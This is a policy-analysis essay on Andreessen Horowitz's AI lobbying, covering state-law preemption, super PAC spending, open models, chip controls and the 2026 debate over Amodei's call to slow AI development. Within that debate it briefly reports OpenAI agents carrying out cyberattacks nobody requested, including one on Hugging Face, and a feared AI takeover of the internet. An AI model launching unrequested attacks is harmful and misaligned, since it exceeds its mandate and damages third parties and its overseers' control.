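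An executive order cannot cancel a state law; only Congress or a court can. The federal government could challenge state AI laws in court using the interstate commerce objection that a16z raised against SB 1047, but that argument would not be easy to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bars the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of the pigs.

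The administration also lobbied state legislators directly. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He campaigned against the AI industry's political money and won his race for the state Senate.

a16z meanwhile published a fuller account of the federal law it wanted. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* has nine parts, and it accepts more regulation than Andreessen's 2023 essay did. Children under 13 could use AI services only with a parent's consent. Developers of the more powerful base models would have to publish basic facts, such as who built the model, when it was released and what it is for. A federal office would test models for dangerous capabilities, including "the ability to evade human control", a danger that Andreessen had dismissed as superstition.

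The required disclosures don't cover a model's safety tests. If a federal law requiring only these disclosures replaced the states' rules on model development, developers would have to tell the public less about the risks of frontier models than some states already require. The roadmap says that the United States "must win the global AI race" but doesn't mention China by name. In another newsletter, *Who regulates AI*, a16z contrasted American developers who must navigate conflicting state laws with their competitors abroad.

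Congress produced several drafts in 2026. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter compromise. The draft would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

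That draft separates two requests a16z had made together, for one national rulebook and for no burdensome rules on development. A national rulebook can be stricter than the state laws it replaces. If the concern is that regulation slows American developers and helps China, federal power to stop a release should worry a16z more than most state laws do.

### Would one rulebook help startups most?

The firm mainly defends preemption by extending the compliance-cost argument in its SB 1047 letter to many state laws at once. Perault added that a large company can assign spare engineers to adapt a product to a new state law, while a startup might have to take engineers away from building its product. On this argument, a patchwork of laws would inconvenience big platforms but could "cripple Little Tech".

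Compliance work often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, and fifty versions of a rule are worse than one. These are sound objections to state laws, but their strength depends on which companies the laws cover. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Very few startups come near either threshold. The objections fit Colorado's 2024 law better because, as first passed, it put duties on companies of many sizes that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending.

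As with SB 1047, helping startups would not necessarily speed up frontier AI development. Relief from a law like Colorado's would benefit many small companies, but few of them compete with DeepSeek to build the best model.

### Access and campaign money

By early 2026 a16z had unusual access to the people writing federal AI policy. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported that the firm was "regularly the first outside call" for top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides when they considered moves that might affect technology companies' AI plans. The calls went to Collin McCune, its chief Washington lobbyist and a co-author of the March 2025 recommendations. The report relies on current and former aides, who are well placed to know whom officials call, so it is stronger evidence of the firm's access than of how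 often officials took its advice.

The firm also paid for a campaign to elect friendlier legislators. In August 2025 a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million and would support both Democrats and Republicans. In its founding statement, the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or enable China to pull ahead in AI.

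Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The main committee raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from the firm and its founders, according to federal filings cited in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs policy advertisements and does not have to disclose its donors.

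China appeared in at least one of the network's election advertisements. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, the network's Republican arm spent about $372,000 promoting Chris Gober, a candidate for Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement never mentioned AI explicitly. It called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". He won the nomination. The message suited Republican primary voters but did not address state AI laws, the issue that most concerned the network's donors.

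The network's largest fight was in New York, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost the Democratic primary for Congress in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

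After that the network grew more cautious. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and attributed the retreat to public anger over data centres and jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan reported that the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million left, still seeking national rules.

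AI and cryptocurrency were the main causes behind the firm's political spending. a16z and its founders had given more to federal campaigns than any other known donor in the 2026 elections, ahead of George Soros at $102.9 million and Elon Musk at $85 million, according to a New York Times count relayed by The Latin Times. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the two industries' super PACs together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates. The losses suggest that the firm has had more success with officials in Washington than with voters, but they do not show that voters rejected preemption, since people had many reasons for their choices.

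### Johnston's critique of the portfolio

In January 2026 Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, examined a16z's motives by surveying 18 companies it had funded. He argued that the light regulation a16z favours would protect these companies' profits. They include gambling platforms, companion apps that he links to suicide, and a website that hosted thousands of models for making deepfakes, 96 percent of which targeted identifiable women.

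One of the companies, Doublespeed, received $1 million through an a16z programme for young startups. It uses racks of real phones to run fake social media accounts, which post AI-generated advertisements as if they came from ordinary people. The founder said the kind of food supplement marketing he used to do should probably be illegal, but a leak in December 2025 revealed that Doublespeed's accounts were promoting supplements too.

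Johnston chose the firm's "most notorious" investments, so his survey cannot show what a typical a16z company does. The firm did not respond to his request for comment, but its roadmap offers a partial answer, stating that a16z's funds last 10 to 20 years and that insecure or misleading products would be bad for its own investors. A long fund life gives the firm a reason to care about its reputation, but evidently did not stop it from taking a small stake in a company that sells fake accounts.

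Most of the conduct Johnston describes is also harmful use, which a16z says the law should punish. His evidence therefore weakens the claim that existing laws are nearly sufficient more than it weakens the case for regulating use, since some of these companies built their products around gaps in those laws. The China argument gives little reason to leave the gaps open, because a ban on networks of fake accounts would not delay American frontier models. Doublespeed did mention foreign rivals in its promotional video, which included the line "why let Russia and China have all the fun?"

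## Chinese open models, chip controls and the 2026 slowdown dispute

Up to 2025, a16z used the China argument mainly against rules on American developers. Its positions on measures that target China directly are a better test of how much it fears a Chinese lead, because a firm that fears one above everything else should support some of these measures even when they cost it money.

### Chip controls and investment in China

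Perault and McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist, discussed export controls in a September 2025 a16z podcast episode, *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. When the host raised China, McCune said "we have to win", but added that the firm had spent most of its time on how governments regulate models and their use, not on export controls. He said many people had "panned" the Biden administration's January 2025 Diffusion Rule as too restrictive. His comment is weak evidence of his view on chip sales to China, because earlier controls already covered China and the rule mostly added limits for other countries.

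McCune was more favorable to limiting American investment in Chinese companies, saying he was "super supportive of that concept". Such limits would have little effect on a16z because, as he pointed out, it invests mainly in American companies.

He worried more about export limits on AI models themselves. He argued that such limits could inadvertently stop Americans from publishing open models, since nobody can keep a published model inside one country. He also wanted to keep powerful American technology away from China's army and ruling party, but he didn't explain how to do that with a model that anyone can download.

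Money alone does not easily explain the firm's near silence on chips. Chip controls mostly hurt companies that sell chips, such as Nvidia, and an American startup might gain if fewer buyers competed for the supply. A simpler explanation is that a16z's policy staff work on whatever affects startups most, as the Little Tech agenda promised. That is a normal way to run a lobbying team, but it would be surprising if Chinese dominance were the firm's first concern.

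### The case for American open models

In October 2025 Anjney Midha called open source "China's game right now". a16z set out its response in April 2026 in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue there that startups and researchers around the world will build on open models because they are cheap and easy to modify. The paper says whoever supplies those models will control the "default layer" of AI and influence the values built into it. It accepts that America's closed models lead the world, but says China leads in open ones.

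They support this with three figures. They write that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. A study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, found that Chinese open models reached 30 percent of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

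The 80 percent figure leaves out every developer who uses only closed models. If a quarter of startups built on open models, only a fifth of all startups would be using Chinese ones. The 30 percent figure is a peak share of traffic through OpenRouter, so it misses people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Downloads are also an imprecise measure, because one company's servers can download the same model many times. The figures show that Chinese open models are popular, but none is specific to American startups, let alone to those a16z has funded.

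Ramaswamy and Perault want officials to praise open source in public, consider it when they buy software, release the government's own AI tools openly and pay for shared computing power. They also want lawmakers to "ban the bans" on open models and to avoid rules that would amount to bans, such as a duty to revoke an irrevocable licence. They want export rules to keep their traditional exemption for open source. They do not ask for tighter limits on chips, although Chinese developers need chips to train the models that worry them.

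They partly blame American policymakers for China's position, arguing that talk of licences and bans after 2022 "likely cast a shadow" over open development. There is little evidence for this. By their own account the restrictive proposals failed, and a Biden administration review recommended against limits on open models. American companies also had a commercial reason to keep their best models closed, since they earn money by selling access.

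Chip controls are meant to keep China's capabilities behind America's. In the paper, Ramaswamy and Perault have a different idea of winning. They want the rest of the world to build on American models, which an open model encourages even if Chinese engineers download it too. One can reasonably prefer influence abroad to secrecy, but free publication makes a lead in capability harder to keep. a16z therefore cannot object that a safety rule endangers that lead without explaining why open release is worth the same risk.

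### The July 2026 letter

That summer there were reports that the US government might ban Chinese models. On 24 July a16z and 24 other companies and organisations signed Nvidia's public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and Y Combinator, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose best models are closed.

The signatories urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" that would weaken competition or drive innovation overseas. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. They did not mention China or a ban on Chinese models, though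 their argument would count against such a ban.

Critics could see the letter as a defence of cheap inputs for a16z's companies. Ramaswamy and Perault cite research that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent. Lower prices help startups that build products on other companies' models, and a16z has done very well from such businesses. In *A16z's Martin Casado*, Dotan (2026) reported that two of its investments, the coding tool Cursor and OpenRouter, were acquired within four days of each other that summer. Dotan called the Cursor deal the biggest exit of its kind ever, and OpenRouter returned more than 50 times the investment in two years. OpenRouter gave its customers access to Chinese models, so it had a direct interest in keeping that access.

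The firm's record also supports a more generous reading. In 2023, well before Chinese models became popular with American startups, Andreessen asked for open-source AI to face no regulatory barriers, and a16z used the same argument against SB 1047. The firm's investments also give it mixed incentives. It has funded Mistral and Black Forest Labs, two European developers of open models that also signed the letter and might gain customers if Washington banned their Chinese competitors.

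A ban would not obviously protect the American lead either. An American company can run a Chinese open model on its own servers without sending data to China. The model might still contain hidden flaws or political bias, and heavy use could leave American companies dependent on Chinese developers. Those are reasons to test the models or keep them out of sensitive systems, but a general ban would raise costs for American startups. So a16z could oppose a ban and still sincerely fear China.

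The letter's defence of distillation is harder to reconcile with that fear. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is one way for Chinese developers to catch up with American ones cheaply. The signatories call it a widely used and legitimate technique. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a problem, but want targeted legal and commercial remedies instead of sweeping restrictions. That approach would leave room to act against Chinese copying while protecting startups that use the same technique.

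### Washington's restrictions and Masnick's charge

The Trump administration had meanwhile begun to restrict American models. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order that encouraged developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models, in order to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order was voluntary and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. The administration had softened an earlier draft. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* cited this as support for the view that technology executives hold "astonishing sway" over the White House.

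The restrictions stopped looking voluntary within weeks, when the government made Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were off the market for twenty days. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, not even the administration.

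Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, quoted Ball in his 29 June article *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. Masnick wrote that Andreessen and Horowitz had justified their support for Trump partly by the threat Biden posed to AI, yet said nothing when Trump went much further. He concluded that they had really wanted access and power. His earlier Techdirt article, *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*, recalled Andreessen's warning that Biden's approach would bring "tyranny far beyond anything even imagined by the Communists and Fascists". Biden's arrangement with OpenAI and Anthropic had been a voluntary testing programme.

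Masnick is right about the contrast. Andreessen and Horowitz had publicly attacked Biden's policy for far smaller demands, and the China argument applies more obviously to withdrawing America's best models than to most state laws. Coinlive described a long satirical post about AI regulation that Andreessen made on X around the same time. By Coinlive's account, the post mocked regulators in general, and Coinlive did not connect it to the June restrictions.

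Masnick's conclusion about motive goes further than his evidence. He relies partly on the founders' complaints in 2024 that Biden would not meet them and that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission had ignored at least half a dozen requests. His other main source is Jason Calacanis, an investor outside a16z, who said that Silicon Valley had turned on Biden because he "didn't return their calls". Calacanis was talking about the industry as a whole and said he was not describing his own beliefs. A firm that talks to the White House as often as a16z does could also have objected in private. Horowitz had also said in the 2024 podcast that when things happen that need regulation, "then we should regulate them", which leaves room for action against a proven danger.

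Masnick also mentions reports that Meta was the only leading American developer to refuse the government's pre-release checks. Andreessen sits on Meta's board, but those reports contain no evidence that he was involved in the refusal.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, so progress might outrun people's ability to control it. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet.

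He did not think a pause would have made sense in 2023, when Andreessen wrote his essay, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

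Amodei fears a Chinese lead too. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full stop to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still called for binding law, including risk assessments, audits and a limit on how fast companies may use AI to improve AI.

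Andreessen and Amodei therefore share a premise about China but reach opposite conclusions about regulation. Amodei would use chip controls to protect the American lead and spend part of the time gained on safety. Anyone who opposes regulation on the basis of Andreessen's view of China still has to show why this plan would fail.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, we should assume that the United States would still control it.

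Amodei has commercial interests too. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, and chip controls would hold back the companies that make them. Rules that bind every American developer would also limit what Anthropic loses by slowing down. But Anthropic has accepted some delay before any law requires it. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

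The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the September call. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had argued against slowing down two days earlier. Amodei's plan conflicts with a16z's principle of regulating AI's use rather than its development. McCune had responded to a similar idea a year earlier, on the September 2025 podcast, by comparing AI licensing to nuclear regulation. He said the United States had built two or three new nuclear plants in fifty years under that regulation, and that if AI went the same way, "you lose to China". His warning is a serious objection to a permit system with no deadline but a weaker one to a wait of fixed length, although the audits Amodei wants could add delays that are harder to predict.

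### The size of the lead and the cost of a delay

In June 2026 David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) similarly estimates a research lead of a few months. These figures allow a rough upper limit on how much of that lead the US would lose through a delay. The table assumes all American progress stops for the whole period while China continues at full speed.

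| Delay | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own wait) | 8% | 5% |
| Six weeks (Anthropic's training delay) | 23% | 15% |
| 60 days (lower end of the proposed law) | 33% | 22% |
| 90 days (upper end of the proposed law) | 49% | 33% |

In practice, any one delay should set American developers back less. During the wait, researchers could keep working with older models and companies could keep selling their existing ones. Chinese developers who learn by copying American models would also have less to copy. But waits before every new generation of models would add up, and the total could matter with a lead of six months.

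Parrack argues that the United States can afford to slow down because its main advantage over China is computing power, of which it has about nine times as much. He estimates that a leading American company has around 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival, but that this might make its research only 1.9 times as fast, because researchers cannot run every experiment at once. An American company could therefore give up some of its research lead, spend much of its computing power on safety and security, and still keep pace. Parrack adds that time spent on security would protect the lead, since a rival can quickly eliminate it by stealing a model.

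Ordinary safety laws would reduce America's lead over China much less than a mandatory wait would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that they would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. On its figures, a tenfold American advantage in computing power would shrink to about 9.8 times.

These calculations depend on the United States keeping its advantage in chips. Anthropic credits that advantage partly to export controls, and Parrack treats their possible failure as one of the main objections to his case. The United States can accept a safety rule or a short wait if the controls work, but a16z's warnings about delay become stronger if they fail. A firm that opposes regulation because of China therefore has good reason to take a clear position on the controls.

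Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because that is far longer than the American lead, Lifland argued, it would probably require an agreement with China. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof" that the United States wants technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. The two governments have still taken a small first step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
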